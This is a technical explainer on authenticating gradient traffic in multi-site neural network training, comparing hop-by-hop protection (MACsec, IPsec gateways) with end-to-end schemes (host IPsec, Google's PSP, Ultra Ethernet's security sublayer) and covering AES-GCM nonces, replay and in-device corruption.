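# Hop-by-hop and end-to-end authentication of gradient messages in distributed training

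## How gradients travel and what authentication proves

Developers train large neural networks on thousands of accelerators, such as graphics processors (GPUs). At every training step, the accelerators exchange intermediate results across buses, network cards, switches and sometimes long-distance fibre. Any device on the way can corrupt the data, through a fault or because an attacker controls it. Operators can protect each link or tunnel, so that the device at its far end checks the data it receives. They can also have the sending endpoint attach a check that only the receiving endpoint verifies. How much tampering either approach detects depends on the data's route and on who holds the keys.

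### Why workers exchange gradients

In each training iteration, the software runs a batch of data through the model and computes a gradient, a list of numbers, one per model parameter, that describes how the batch would change the model. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, describe the most widely used way of distributing this work. Every worker (one training process, usually driving one accelerator; also called a rank) holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. Different shares produce different gradients, so the copies would diverge if each worker applied only its own gradient. The workers therefore perform an all-reduce, which sums their gradients and gives every worker the same result. As a result, a number altered during the exchange can end up in every copy of the model.

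The software computes gradients from the last layer of the model back to the first and collects them in buckets, typically of tens to hundreds of megabytes. It starts an all-reduce on each bucket while it is still computing the gradients for the next.

### A ring all-reduce with three workers

NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL, offers several all-reduce algorithms. The ring is the simplest to follow, because each worker sends only to its right-hand neighbour and receives only from its left-hand one. In a ring of workers 0, 1 and 2, each worker cuts its bucket into chunks a, b and c, and a0 is worker 0's version of chunk a.

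| Send | Worker 0 to 1 | Worker 1 to 2 | Worker 2 to 0 | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a0 | b1 | c2 | partial sum (one share) |
| 2 | c2+c0 | a0+a1 | b1+b2 | partial sum (two shares) |
| 3 | b0+b1+b2 | c0+c1+c2 | a0+a1+a2 | finished sum |
| 4 | a0+a1+a2 | b0+b1+b2 | c0+c1+c2 | finished sum, forwarded |

Sends 1 and 2 form the reduce-scatter phase, in which a worker adds its own share to what it receives and passes the result on. After send 2, worker 2 adds a2 and holds the finished chunk a, while worker 0 holds the finished b and worker 1 the finished c. Sends 3 and 4 form the all-gather phase, in which the workers pass the finished chunks around unchanged until each has all three. Suppose workers 0, 1 and 2 computed 0.2, −0.1 and 0.5 for one parameter in chunk a. Worker 0 sends 0.2 to worker 1, and worker 1 sends 0.1 to worker 2. Worker 2 gets the total, 0.6, and sends it to worker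 0, which forwards it to worker 1.

With k workers, each chunk is sent k−1 times as a partial sum and k−1 times as the finished sum. *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) traces this in the library's code, where one operation performs the last addition, stores the result and sends it on.

The bytes of a partial sum change at every worker. Worker 2 cannot use a tag that worker 0 computed over a0, because worker 2 receives only a0+a1. The endpoint of each message in the reduce-scatter phase is therefore the next worker in the ring, not the worker that will use the finished sum. The bytes of the finished sum do not change, so one tag could in principle accompany it around the ring. NCCL also supports algorithms in which network switches do some of the addition, so the bytes legitimately change inside the network.

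### The path of one chunk

Consider the message a0+a1 on its way from worker 1 to worker 2, with the two workers in different data centres.

Worker 1's accelerator performs the addition and writes the result into a buffer, in pieces of up to 512 KiB when NCCL is using its protocol for large messages. According to Hu and colleagues, if the accelerator and the network card are attached to the same switch on the server's internal bus (PCIe), the buffer is in the accelerator's own memory and the card reads it directly. This is a form of remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which network cards move data between machines' memories without involving the operating system. If they are not on the same switch, the accelerator first copies the data into host memory and the card reads it from there. A CPU thread starts the transfer in both cases, but on the direct route the gradient doesn't pass through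 the CPU or host memory.

Before any data moves, the receiver sends a short clear-to-send message containing its buffer's address and an access key for writing to it. This message is also worth protecting, since it determines where in memory the gradients land.

The network card cuts the data into packets and sends them to the site's switches. Ultra Ethernet, an industry standard for AI networks, allows the card to send each packet of a chunk along a different path (Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues, 2025, *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations*). At the edge of the site, the packets reach a gateway, which encrypts outgoing traffic and decrypts incoming traffic. Cisco sells a router for this position that has a throughput of 51.2 terabits per second and built-in support for the link protocol MACsec and the tunnel protocol IPsec, according to Techzine's *Cisco scales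 up Silicon One offering with P200 for scale across workloads*. After crossing the long-distance fibre, the data passes through the receiving site's gateway, switches, network card and bus to the memory of worker 2's accelerator, which adds a2.

Power and cooling limits push clusters of more than 100,000 accelerators past what one data centre can hold, so training now spans multiple sites (Shilov, 2026, *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers*). Links between sites usually offer less bandwidth than links within a site and so become bottlenecks, according to Telecompaper's *DriveNets partners WhiteFiber to deploy logical AI supercluster*. Vendors are narrowing the gap. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026) advertises a two-site cluster with 136 terabits per second over 83 kilometres of fibre and a round trip of 0.9 milliseconds. Light takes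 about 0.8 milliseconds to travel that distance and back through glass, which leaves roughly 0.1 milliseconds for all the equipment.

### Checksums, message authentication codes, signatures and encryption

| Mechanism | Accidental change | Deliberate change | Who can forge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum | detects | misses | anyone |
| Message authentication code | detects | detects | anyone with the secret key, including the verifier |
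| Signature | detects | detects | only the holder of the private key |
| Encryption alone | no dependable check | no dependable check | anyone can alter the ciphertext |

A checksum is a short value computed from the data by a public rule. It catches random bit errors well, but an attacker who changes the data can recompute the checksum to match. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, therefore holds that the checksum needs cryptographic protection through a keyed hash or a signature.

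A message authentication code is a short tag computed with a shared secret key. (It is commonly abbreviated MAC, but the MAC in MACsec stands for media access control.) If exactly two parties hold the key, the receiver of a valid tag can conclude that the other party made it. If all members of a job share one group key, the receiver learns only that some member made it, so a compromised worker could send messages in any other worker's name.

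A signature closes that gap because making one requires the private key, while anyone with the public key can verify it. LinuxSecurity's *Security Dictionary* points out that nobody except the owner needs to have the private key. Signatures therefore provide origin authentication, which is proof of which party produced a message.

Encryption hides data but does little by itself to stop changes. In the widely used counter mode, the sender combines each bit of the data with a bit of a secret key stream. Dworkin (2007), in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, the US standard on the subject, warns that flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the decrypted text. Because computers store the sign of a floating-point number in a single bit, an attacker who knows the layout of a gradient message could reverse the sign of every number in it without learning the key or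 any of the values.

None of these mechanisms shows that a gradient is correct. A worker with a bad batch or malicious code still produces valid tags for bad gradients.

### AES-GCM, nonces and replay

Most protocols that protect gradient traffic use AES-GCM, a cipher that encrypts data and produces a 16-byte authentication tag. The sender supplies a secret key, the data, a nonce (a value that must never be used twice with the same key) and, optionally, header fields that are authenticated but not encrypted. The receiver recomputes the tag and gets the data if the tags match, or an error if they don't. A variant called GMAC produces the tag without encrypting anything.

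The tag has a simple algebraic form. The cipher splits the header and ciphertext, plus a record of their lengths, into 16-byte blocks X₁ to Xₙ, derives a secret number H from the key, and computes

tag = (X₁·Hⁿ ⊕ X₂·Hⁿ⁻¹ ⊕ … ⊕ Xₙ·H) ⊕ mask,

where ⊕ is bitwise exclusive-or, the multiplication takes place in a finite field, and the mask depends on the key and the nonce. If a sender uses one nonce for two messages, the masks are equal. Anyone who combines the two tags cancels them and is left with a polynomial equation in which H is the only unknown. Solving it is practical, and an attacker with H can compute valid tags for altered messages. In Dworkin's words, the authentication assurance "essentially is lost".

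Nonce reuse is an easy mistake in a training cluster. If a thousand workers share a group key and each numbers its messages from zero, their nonces collide from the first message. The standard prevents this by building the nonce from a field that identifies the device and a counter that the device advances.

When nonces are handled properly, the best forgery method Dworkin describes succeeds with a probability of about n/2ᵗ, for a message of n blocks and a tag of t bits. A 512 KiB piece of a gradient has 2¹⁵ blocks, so the odds of a forgery are about 1 in 2¹¹³ with a 16-byte tag and about 1 in 131,000 with a 4-byte tag. NIST, the US standards institute, is revising the standard and will drop tags shorter than 12 bytes, according to its *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026).

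A valid tag also doesn't show when the sender made it, so an attacker can record a genuine message and send it again later, which is called replay. Last iteration's chunk a has the same length and format as this iteration's, and its tag still verifies. To prevent replay, the receiver has to reject nonces it has already seen, or the sender has to include a sequence number or timestamp in the data the tag covers. For gradients, the useful labels would be the iteration, the bucket and the step in the ring, and only the training software has all three readily available.

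### Hop-by-hop, end-to-end and the question of where the end is

In hop-by-hop authentication, devices along the path add and remove integrity checks on each link or tunnel. In end-to-end authentication, the sending endpoint adds a check that only the receiving endpoint verifies, and the devices between them hold no key for it.

Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) make the classic case for end-to-end checks in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*. They argue that some functions can be implemented completely and correctly only with the help of the applications at the two ends. In one of their examples, a network at M.I.T. used a checksum on every packet at each hop between gateways, so programmers assumed that delivery was reliable. Then one gateway developed a fault and swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes while copying data from its input buffer to its output buffer. The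 checksums covered the links but not the gateway's memory, so they didn't detect the errors. The gateway corrupted source files of an operating system, and their owners had to repair them by hand from old printouts.

Cryptography does not remove this gap. A gateway that verifies one tag, strips it and computes another can change the data in between, either through a fault or because an attacker controls it. An end-to-end checksum would have caught the M.I.T. fault, but an attacker could change the data and recompute the checksum. To detect changes made by a compromised gateway, the endpoints need a key that the gateway does not have. Saltzer and colleagues make much the same case about encryption inside the network: the operator must trust the network with the keys, the data is unencrypted once it enters the target machine, and the application still has to check authenticity.

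The paper also accepts that error checking in the lower layers is useful. Suppose a network loses one packet in a hundred and the application checks only complete files. A file of 1,000 packets would arrive intact about once in 23,000 attempts. Checking and resending on each hop repairs such losses quickly, so the paper treats it as a way to improve performance. These checks need not be perfect because the end-to-end check remains. This matters for training because a poor connection leaves expensive accelerators idle. The paper also describes a separate use for network-level encryption, which stops a misbehaving program from sending data out in readable form.

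Proponents of the end-to-end argument describe it as a guideline, not a rule, and applying it requires some care to identify the ends. Gradient traffic has at least three possible ends.

Ultra Ethernet can encrypt and authenticate traffic between "fabric endpoints", each of which is roughly a network card. Hoefler and colleagues call this end-to-end protection. Switches and gateways cannot alter the protected traffic undetected, but the protection does not cover the server's bus or host memory.

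If the training process makes and verifies the tags, the network card doesn't have to be trusted either. But software on the CPU can tag only data that it handles, and data sent directly from the accelerator to the card bypasses it. The process must either avoid the direct route or have the accelerator compute the tag.

Lee and colleagues studied NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, which trusts only the processor and accelerator packages and treats every connection between them as hostile. The sending accelerator encrypts and tags its chunk at every step of the ring, and the receiver verifies the tag as it takes in the chunk. In the all-gather phase, an intermediate accelerator decrypts each finished chunk and encrypts it again before forwarding it, although the numbers have not changed. In the design they describe, accelerators are the endpoints only for traffic inside a server, where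 they authenticate messages to one another. A protected virtual machine on the CPU handles communication with the network.

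## Protecting each link or tunnel: MACsec and IPsec

Once a gradient leaves the server, network equipment can protect it without help from the training software. MACsec protects Ethernet frames between neighbouring ports. IPsec protects IP packets between two machines that may have many routers between them. Both can use AES-GCM, so their authentication tags can be equally hard to forge. They differ in how far a tag travels before a device checks and removes it.

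### What a MACsec port adds to a frame

A frame is the unit in which a network card or switch port sends data over an Ethernet link. IEEE's *Media Access Control (MAC) Security* (2018) defines MACsec, in which the sending port inserts a header called the SecTAG after the frame's addresses and appends an authentication tag, called the integrity check value.

| Part of the frame | Bytes | Authenticated | Encrypted |
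|---|---|---|---|
| Destination and source addresses | 12 | yes | no |
| SecTAG | 8 or 16 | yes | no |
| Data, including the IP packet and any VLAN label | variable | yes | optional |
| Authentication tag | 8 to 16 | – | no |
| Frame check sequence (an ordinary checksum) | 4 | no | no |

A VLAN label is a number that assigns the frame to one of several virtual networks on the same equipment.

The SecTAG holds a packet number and a two-bit number that identifies the key the receiver should use. Where needed, it also holds an 8-byte identifier for the sender. For each frame, the port takes the next packet number, builds the SecTAG and runs the cipher over the addresses, the SecTAG and the data. In the default version, the sender's identifier and the packet number form the nonce, so a port needs a new key before its packet numbers run out to avoid repeating a nonce under the same key.

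Encryption is optional. With authentication alone, monitoring tools along the link can still read the traffic, but they can't change it without the next port detecting the change.

### What the next port checks and removes

The port at the other end of the link uses the SecTAG to find the key. It rejects frames whose packet numbers are too old, recomputes the authentication tag and drops the frame if the tags differ. If they match, it strips the SecTAG and the authentication tag and passes the original frame to the switch's forwarding logic.

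Besides this strict setting, IEEE defines a "check" setting, one of several controls that let operators introduce MACsec in stages without cutting off traffic. In that setting, the port counts frames that arrive without a SecTAG but still delivers them, so an attacker on the link doesn't need to forge a tag. A network with MACsec may therefore have no protection against tampering if the operator has left the port in this setting.

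Replay protection also depends on the range of packet numbers that the port accepts. The operator can widen this range if frames can arrive out of order, but frames within it have no replay protection. An attacker could deliver a genuine gradient frame twice, and the RDMA protocol, which numbers its own packets, would have to discard the duplicate.

After the check, the switch looks up the destination and puts the frame in a queue. The outgoing port then computes a new tag using its own key and packet number. Suppose worker 1's partial sum a0+a1 passes through two switches and a gateway at its own site, then a gateway and two switches at worker 2's site. If every link uses MACsec, the ports make and verify seven tags. Inside each of the six devices, the partial sum is unprotected from when the incoming port strips one tag until the outgoing port computes the next.

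IEEE states that MACsec "cannot protect against attacks facilitated by the trusted components themselves". A valid tag proves that the port at the other end of the link sent the frame, but it is no evidence that worker 1 computed the numbers in it.

### When one hop is a whole circuit

An operator that leases a circuit between two sites can run MACsec across all of it, treating the provider's network as a single link. The provider's switches forward the protected frames without holding a key, so if one of them alters a frame, its tag no longer verifies. This hop may span hundreds of kilometres and many devices, but the protection still ends at the operator's own routers, which handle the data unprotected.

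IEEE also allows MACsec between the operator and the provider, or between the provider's own switches. In those cases, the provider's devices check and remove the tags, so the operator has to trust those devices. An operator that wants both protection across the circuit and an authenticated connection to the provider needs two layers of MACsec on the same port.

The provider's switches may need the VLAN label to forward a frame, but ordinary MACsec encrypts that label. Cisco's configuration guide for 8000 series routers (2025) describes a variant, WAN MACsec, that leaves the provider's label readable. Someone who changes the label could send the frame to the wrong place. According to IEEE, a MACsec port that receives the misdirected frame will reject it because the port uses different keys.

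Providers may also block the messages that set up the keys. Cisco (2022) found this in a test with the data-centre company Equinix, using two routers and a 10-gigabit circuit between Miami, Florida, and Ashburn, Virginia. Equinix's service dropped the standard key-agreement messages, so the testers changed the messages' destination address and protocol number to values the service would carry. The routers then set up keys and exchanged protected traffic. The test shows that MACsec can cross a shared provider network, but the circuit had only about one five-thousandth of the capacity of the 51.2-terabit router that Cisco now sells for joining AI sites.

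A provider's network can also reorder frames that have different priorities, and the receiving port may then treat late frames as replays. The operator can widen the replay window, with the drawback described above, or give each priority its own channel with separate packet numbers, so the port can keep strict ordering within each channel.

### IPsec between two gateways

MACsec needs an Ethernet connection or a service that imitates one, while IPsec works across any IP network. *IP Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)* (Kent, 2005) defines the IPsec packet format most relevant to gradient messages. In ESP's tunnel mode, a gateway puts the whole original packet inside a new one.

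| Part of the packet | Bytes | Authenticated | Encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer IP header | 20 or more | no | no |
| Security parameters index | 4 | yes | no |
| Sequence number | 4 | yes | no |
| Initialization vector, if the cipher needs one | variable | yes | no |
| Original IP packet | variable | yes | yes |
| Padding and trailer | 2 to 257 | yes | yes |
| Authentication tag | variable | – | no |

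In the same example, worker 1's network card addresses a packet of a0+a1 to worker 2's network card. The gateway at the first site looks up the security association, which is the set of keys and settings the two gateways agreed on through a separate protocol, usually IKE. It adds the next sequence number, encrypts the original packet and computes the tag. It also puts an outer header in front, which carries only the two gateways' addresses.

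Routers along the way read the outer header and change parts of it, such as the counter that limits how many routers a packet may cross. The tag doesn't cover that header, so an attacker can misdirect or lose the packet by rewriting the outer addresses, but can't alter the gradient inside without invalidating the tag. The gateway at the second site uses the security parameters index to find the right association, checks the sequence number and the tag, and decrypts the packet. It then removes the outer header and sends the original packet into the site's network.

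The tunnel protects packets only between its two gateways, so an attacker who controls a switch inside either site sees the same packets as they would without it. Operators can protect the local links with MACsec, but both gateways still handle the data unprotected.

IPsec's protection also depends on its settings. Kent allows ESP to encrypt without authenticating, because this can be faster and a higher layer may supply its own check, but he warns that encryption alone generally defends only against passive attackers. It would be a poor choice for gradients because it would allow the sign-flipping attack on counter-mode encryption described earlier. Replay checking is optional at the receiver and is available only if the association includes authentication.

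### The same format from host to host

Two hosts can use ESP directly with each other. In transport mode, the sending host keeps the original IP header and inserts the ESP header after it. Gateways and switches forward the packet without a key. The receiving host verifies the tag and drops the packet if any of them altered the authenticated part.

Host-to-host IPsec therefore provides end-to-end authentication with the hosts as endpoints, even though it can use the same cipher and tag as a gateway tunnel. Whether the gateways have to be trusted depends on which machines hold the keys, so it isn't enough to know that IPsec protects the traffic between two sites.

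Moving the keys to the hosts would require the network card to do the IPsec work, because RDMA bypasses the operating system. The card would then be the endpoint. The move would also require more associations. Two gateways can protect all the traffic between their sites with one association in each direction. If each site has 1,000 network cards and any card may contact any card at the other site, there are a million possible pairs. A ring all-reduce uses only a few of them, but other communication patterns use many more.

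### Where current hardware does the work

Makers of inter-site equipment put the encryption in the router's main chip, in a separate chip beside it, or in the optical module that drives the fibre.

According to Cisco, the P200, the main chip in the 51.2-terabit Cisco 8223 router mentioned above, supports MACsec and IPsec at full line rate and processes more than 20 billion packets per second. Cisco describes this as both hop-by-hop and end-to-end protection, but a gateway tunnel ends at routers, so worker 2 still can't tell whether a router changed the data.

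The 8223 also has a large packet buffer to absorb bursts of training traffic. In IEEE's model of a switch, the incoming port removes the tag before forwarding the packet, and the outgoing port adds a new one. If the P200 follows that order, packets wait in the buffer without a tag, and a larger buffer lets them wait longer. Cisco lists other defences for the router, including a tamper-resistant root of trust and a check that only authenticated software and settings run. These make the router harder to take over but don't check the gradients that pass through it.

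Broadcom's chip for the same job is the Jericho4, also rated at 51.2 terabits per second. *Ethernet fabrics for AI Networking* (Vaidya, 2026), a set of Broadcom slides, assigns it to links between sites 1 to 100 kilometres apart. The slides list MACsec among the security options for Ethernet AI networks but do not describe the Jericho4's encryption.

Marvell is moving MACsec into the optical module. *MACsec is moving to the module in scale-across networks* describes Libra and Electra, Marvell's signal processors for pluggable long-distance modules, which have MACsec built in. An operator can replace such a module without replacing the router chip. However, when the module adds the tag, the frame crosses the circuit board from the router chip without the protection it would have if the chip had added the tag. This makes little difference to an attacker who taps the fibre, but someone who can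 tamper with the inside of the router could alter frames before the module tags them.

### The case for protecting links

Link protection covers everything that leaves the port, including gradients, checkpoints, job-control traffic and the clear-to-send messages that carry memory addresses and access keys. It requires no changes to the training software or the communication library. Accelerators can keep sending data directly to the network card, because the data has to cross a port whichever route it took through the server.

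The network's own control messages get the same protection. Switches and routers exchange messages about which paths exist, and an attacker who forges them can divert or cut off traffic. Application-level security can't prevent this. IEEE notes that end-to-end protocols can secure application data but can't necessarily defend the network's components or keep unauthorized traffic away from the machines. A strict MACsec port drops frames from any device that lacks the key. It also counts failures, so the operator can see which link to inspect.

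Someone who taps the cable between two gateways can't read encrypted gradients or change them unnoticed. They also can't see which workers are communicating, because MACsec encrypts the IP header and a gateway tunnel hides the original addresses. Packet sizes and timing remain visible by default, and they could reveal when a job is computing and when it is exchanging gradients. ESP lets gateways add padding and dummy packets to hide these patterns. For MACsec, IEEE's status page for the standard, *802.1AE*, lists a 2023 amendment called MAC Privacy Protection. IEEE's draft of the amendment describes protection against analysis of frame sizes and timing.

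An attacker who taps a link protected by MACsec can still stop its traffic, because MACsec does not authenticate the control frames that Ethernet uses on a single link, including requests to pause transmission. A forged pause request could stall an all-reduce and leave thousands of accelerators idle. Cutting the cable could have the same effect, and neither attack would put false values into the model.

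The approach also scales easily because a MACsec port needs keys only for the other ports on its link, however many workers the cluster has. Operators can enable protection one link at a time. If their main worry is a leased fibre that runs through places they don't control, this gives them a lot of security for little effort.

### Errors inside the devices

The main objection is that nothing checks the data while it is inside a device. Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI* notes that each device decrypts MACsec traffic, so the operator must trust every device on the path. The article promotes Rambus, which sells designs for MACsec, IPsec and Ultra Ethernet security and so gains if customers buy all three. But it agrees on this point with IEEE, which presents MACsec as a complement to end-to-end security.

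The faulty M.I.T. gateway that Saltzer and colleagues described was one case of a wider problem. In *When the CRC and TCP Checksum Disagree*, Stone and Partridge (2000) found that between 1 in 1,100 and 1 in 32,000 packets passed the checks on their links but failed the checksum that TCP computes between the two hosts, although the link checks should have missed only about 1 error in 4 billion. Most of the corruption happened in places that the link checks did not cover, and the causes ranged from memory errors to bugs in TCP software.

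In a message quoted in Stone's *What should e2e protocols know about lower layers?* (2001), Partridge recalled systems that corrupted about one packet in 100. Their faulty network adapters damaged the data after the host had computed the TCP checksum but before the adapter computed the link checksum, so the link checksum matched the damaged data. A MACsec tag computed by the adapter at that point would also have matched the damaged data.

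These figures come from the internet of the late 1990s, so they are weak evidence of error rates in a modern training cluster, but the mechanism still exists. In *How Both TCP and Ethernet Checksums Fail*, Evan Jones describes a switch at Twitter that apparently corrupted packets. Most of them were dropped, but some corrupt data reached a cache, and the errors continued after Twitter replaced the switch, until staff cleared the cache. Jones hypothesizes that a few damaged packets happened to have valid TCP and Ethernet checksums. This is possible because switches, as *Ethernet Checksums Are Not Good Enough for Storage* (2015) points out, recalculate the Ethernet checksum, so it no longer covers the whole path.

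MACsec can make this slightly harder to avoid. A switch that forwards a frame unchanged can also forward the original checksum, so the next check can detect errors introduced inside the switch. MACsec changes the frame on every link, so the checksum has to change too. IEEE forbids any resulting rise in undetected errors and suggests adjusting the old checksum to match the changes, so that errors introduced inside the switch can still be detected at the next check. If the switch instead computed a new checksum from the data in its memory, it would hide those errors.

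In the earlier three-worker example, worker 1 sent a partial sum of 0.1 to worker 2, which added 0.5 and distributed the total of 0.6. Suppose a memory fault in a switch flips the sign bit after the incoming port has verified the frame. The outgoing port computes a valid tag over −0.1, and the next port accepts the frame. Worker 2 then distributes 0.4 instead of 0.6. Comparing the copies of the model would not expose the fault, because every worker applies the same wrong number.

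RDMA over Ethernet has some defence against accidents like this. The sending network card adds a 32-bit checksum over the parts of the packet that should not change on the way, and the receiving card verifies it. This would almost certainly catch the flipped bit in the switch, but it would miss an error that occurred before the sending card computed the checksum. Like any checksum, it also gives no protection against a switch that alters the gradient on purpose.

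## Authentication between network cards: PSP and Ultra Ethernet

If the network cards share a key that the switches don't have, the sending card can protect each packet with an authentication tag instead of a checksum. In the earlier two-site example, the tags on worker 1's partial sum a0+a1 would cross both gateways and all four switches unchanged, and worker 2's card would verify them. The devices in between could still drop or delay packets, but they couldn't change the numbers undetected.

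A network card may exchange data with thousands of others, which makes the number of keys hard to manage. Google's PSP and Ultra Ethernet's security sublayer both let a card compute a key when a packet arrives instead of looking it up in a large table. They differ in who else can compute the same key, which determines whether a valid tag identifies the sender.

### What ordinary RDMA leaves open

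RDMA still has no built-in encryption, according to *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026). Its main access control is a token, like the access key in the clear-to-send message described earlier, which the sender includes unencrypted in its requests to write to the receiver's memory. *sRDMA* (Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2020) calls this weak protection, because an eavesdropper can read sensitive information and modify passing packets. *ReDMArk*, by Rothenberger, Taranov and much the same team, found RDMA's security mechanisms insufficient against attackers in the network and on the end hosts.

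sRDMA was an early attempt at a remedy. It adds a secure connection type to RDMA, and the network cards do the cryptography with symmetric keys. Taranov and colleagues built it on programmable network adapters. In slides for the OpenFabrics Alliance, they list header authentication, packet authentication and payload encryption among its functions. For gradients, the difference between the first two matters a great deal. Header authentication would stop an attacker from redirecting a write to another address, but a switch could keep the header and replace the numbers behind it.

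### How a card derives PSP keys

Google's production machines serve many tenants, so the company wanted a separate key for each connection. Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh (2022), in *Announcing PSP's cryptographic hardware offload at scale is now open source*, explain that the hardware had to support millions of live connections and 100,000 new ones per second at peak. Google considered IPsec, but cards that accelerate it keep the keys and settings for every connection in a table. Each connection takes 256 bytes in each direction, so 10 million connections need about 5 GB, far more than an affordable card could hold. Manufacturers had designed those cards for a small number of tunnels between sites. IPsec also did not support separate keys for individual TCP or UDP connections.

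PSP (a recursive acronym for PSP Security Protocol) removes the table from the receiving card:

1. The receiving card generates a random device key. Nobody can read this key out of the card, including the card's own host.
2. When a connection opens, the receiving host asks its card for a key. The card computes one from the device key and a 4-byte number called the security parameters index. The host sends the index and the new key to the sender over a channel that is already secure.
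3. The sending host supplies the key along with each packet it gives to its own card. The card computes the tag and writes the index into the packet's header.
4. The receiving card reads the index, computes the same key again and verifies the tag. It doesn't need to store the key.

Each direction of a connection uses a different key, which the receiving card derives. If an attacker changes the index, that card derives the wrong key and tag verification fails.

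The receiving card therefore needs the same amount of memory for ten connections as for ten million. The sender still has to store a key for each connection, but it can keep the keys in the host's ordinary memory. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *PSP Security Protocol*, this is acceptable because a delay in fetching a key is less likely to cause packet loss at the sender than at the receiver.

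Only the two ends of a connection have its key, so PSP provides origin authentication between them. However, the hosts handle these keys, so software that takes over a host could steal them.

### What PSP leaves to other software

PSP has no replay protection of its own. TCP discards most replayed packets because it numbers the bytes in each connection and ignores those it has already received. A protocol without such numbers would need another defence.

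When a TCP connection switches from ordinary to PSP-protected traffic, an attacker on the path can delete the first part of the protected data. The attacker does this by shifting TCP's sequence numbers, which are unprotected before the switch. The Linux kernel documentation suggests that applications exchange a special message to mark the start of PSP if they want to prevent this.

PSP also has no standard way to get the key from the receiver to the sender. IKE, the usual key exchange for IPsec, would need changes. *Using the Internet Key Exchange Protocol Version 2 (IKEv2)* (Smyslov, 2026) explains that both parties contribute to an IPsec key and neither can choose it, while in PSP the sender has to use the key that the receiver's card derived. The proposal reuses IKE's message format for distributing group keys, and allows the parties to send a PSP key only after they have authenticated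 each other. It is an individual draft whose security considerations section is blank, and it was due to expire on 5 October 2026. For now, applications can exchange the keys over TLS, the protocol that secures websites, and then switch to PSP.

Hardware is less of an obstacle. Cards from Broadcom, Intel and NVIDIA support PSP, and Linux has supported it since version 6.18, according to Netdev's *What's next for the PSP Security Protocol*. NVIDIA's *Networking Linux Kernel Upstream Release Notes* list support in ConnectX-7 and later cards.

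For gradient traffic, the more serious limit is that Linux attaches PSP keys to TCP connections. In August 2026, the kernel documentation still listed TCP as the only supported protocol. An operator could use Linux's PSP support to protect a job's control connections, or gradients sent over TCP, but not the RDMA transfers that carry gradients directly from accelerator memory. Google designed PSP itself to work with any transport protocol, and RDMA over Ethernet already travels in UDP packets.

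### Ultra Ethernet's secure domains

PSP still requires a key exchange for every connection. This suits Google's long-lived TCP connections better than Ultra Ethernet, where the first packet to arrive can open a connection without a prior exchange. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium (2025) therefore chose a different arrangement for the standard's optional Transport Security Sublayer.

The sublayer groups network cards into secure domains. All members of a domain normally receive the same 256-bit domain key from a management service, which also controls which cards may join. A card can then send protected packets to any other member without first negotiating a key. A domain may contain one training job or several.

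The design's trusted components are the part of each card that holds the keys and does the cryptography, and the software that assigns jobs to domains. Hoefler and colleagues expect operators to protect the route from the card to the accelerator's memory with other mechanisms, such as security extensions for the server's PCIe bus.

To protect a packet, the sending card adds a 12- or 16-byte header containing the domain's number and a counter. The 16-byte form also includes a 4-byte identifier for the sender. The card then obtains a packet key in one of three ways, encrypts the contents with AES-GCM and appends a 16-byte tag.

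| Mode | Packet key | Who can obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | the domain key itself | every member |
| Cluster | derived from the domain key and the sender's identifier or address | every member |
| Client-server | derived from the server's domain key and the client's identifier or address | the server and that client |

In cluster mode, the card uses CMAC, a function that turns a key and a short input into a 16-byte value that looks random to anyone without the key. If K is the domain key and F is a string containing the current epoch (explained below), the sender's identifier and some fixed labels, the card computes

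packet key = CMAC(K, 2‖F) ‖ CMAC(K, 1‖F)

where ‖ means that the values are joined end to end. A third call, CMAC(K, 3‖F), provides a 12-byte mask for the nonce. F can also include part of the packet counter, so that the key changes automatically as the count rises.

The receiver reads the sender's identifier from the packet and repeats the calculation, so it needs no table of senders. Unlike in PSP, the sender needs no table of receivers either.

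Client-server mode is closer to PSP. The server holds the domain key, and each client receives only the key derived for it. The server can recompute any client's key, but a client can't decrypt traffic between the server and another client. The consortium intends this mode for services such as AI inference, where several customers' models may share one cluster.

### Keeping nonces unique under a shared key

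In direct mode, every card uses the same key, which could lead to the nonce collisions described earlier. Ultra Ethernet avoids them by building the 12-byte nonce from the sender's 4-byte identifier, a 2-byte epoch and a 6-byte packet counter.

A 4-byte IPv4 address can replace the identifier, but IPv6 addresses are too long. Without a separate identifier, IPv6 packets use the domain's number, which is the same for every member. The standard forbids this in direct mode, where it would cause collisions, but allows it in cluster mode because each sender has its own key.

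The epoch prevents a card from reusing nonces after it loses power, when its counter may restart at zero. Unless the card has stored the counter, it must get a new epoch from the management service before sending anything.

The card then combines the nonce with the mask by exclusive-or and gives the result to the cipher. Different nonces remain different after the same mask is applied, so uniqueness is preserved. The mask hides the real nonce from anyone watching the network, which makes it harder to attack many keys at once by looking for packets that used the same nonce. Direct mode has no derivation step to produce the mask, and the first version of the standard was unclear about where the mask came from. Version 1.0.3, released in July 2026, clarifies this. The release notes in the Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *Ultra Ethernet Specification* (2026) list no other change to the security sublayer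 for that version.

### Replayed packets

The security sublayer can reject packets from old epochs, but it leaves all other replay protection to the layers above.

Within an open connection, Ultra Ethernet numbers the packets and rejects those it has already processed. The numbers eventually wrap around, so a protected connection has to close after about two billion packets. Opening a connection needs more care, because if a receiver accepted any starting number, an attacker could record the first packets of a connection, wait until it closed and send them again. The receiver would open a new connection and carry out the old instructions.

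Hoefler and colleagues describe two defences. The sender can begin with an empty packet, and the receiver replies with a random starting number, which adds a round trip. Alternatively, the receiver keeps a minimum starting number for the domain and raises it past the last number used whenever a connection closes, so a recorded opening packet has a number below the minimum. The second defence usually avoids the extra round trip, because the receiver tells the sender the new minimum when they close the connection.

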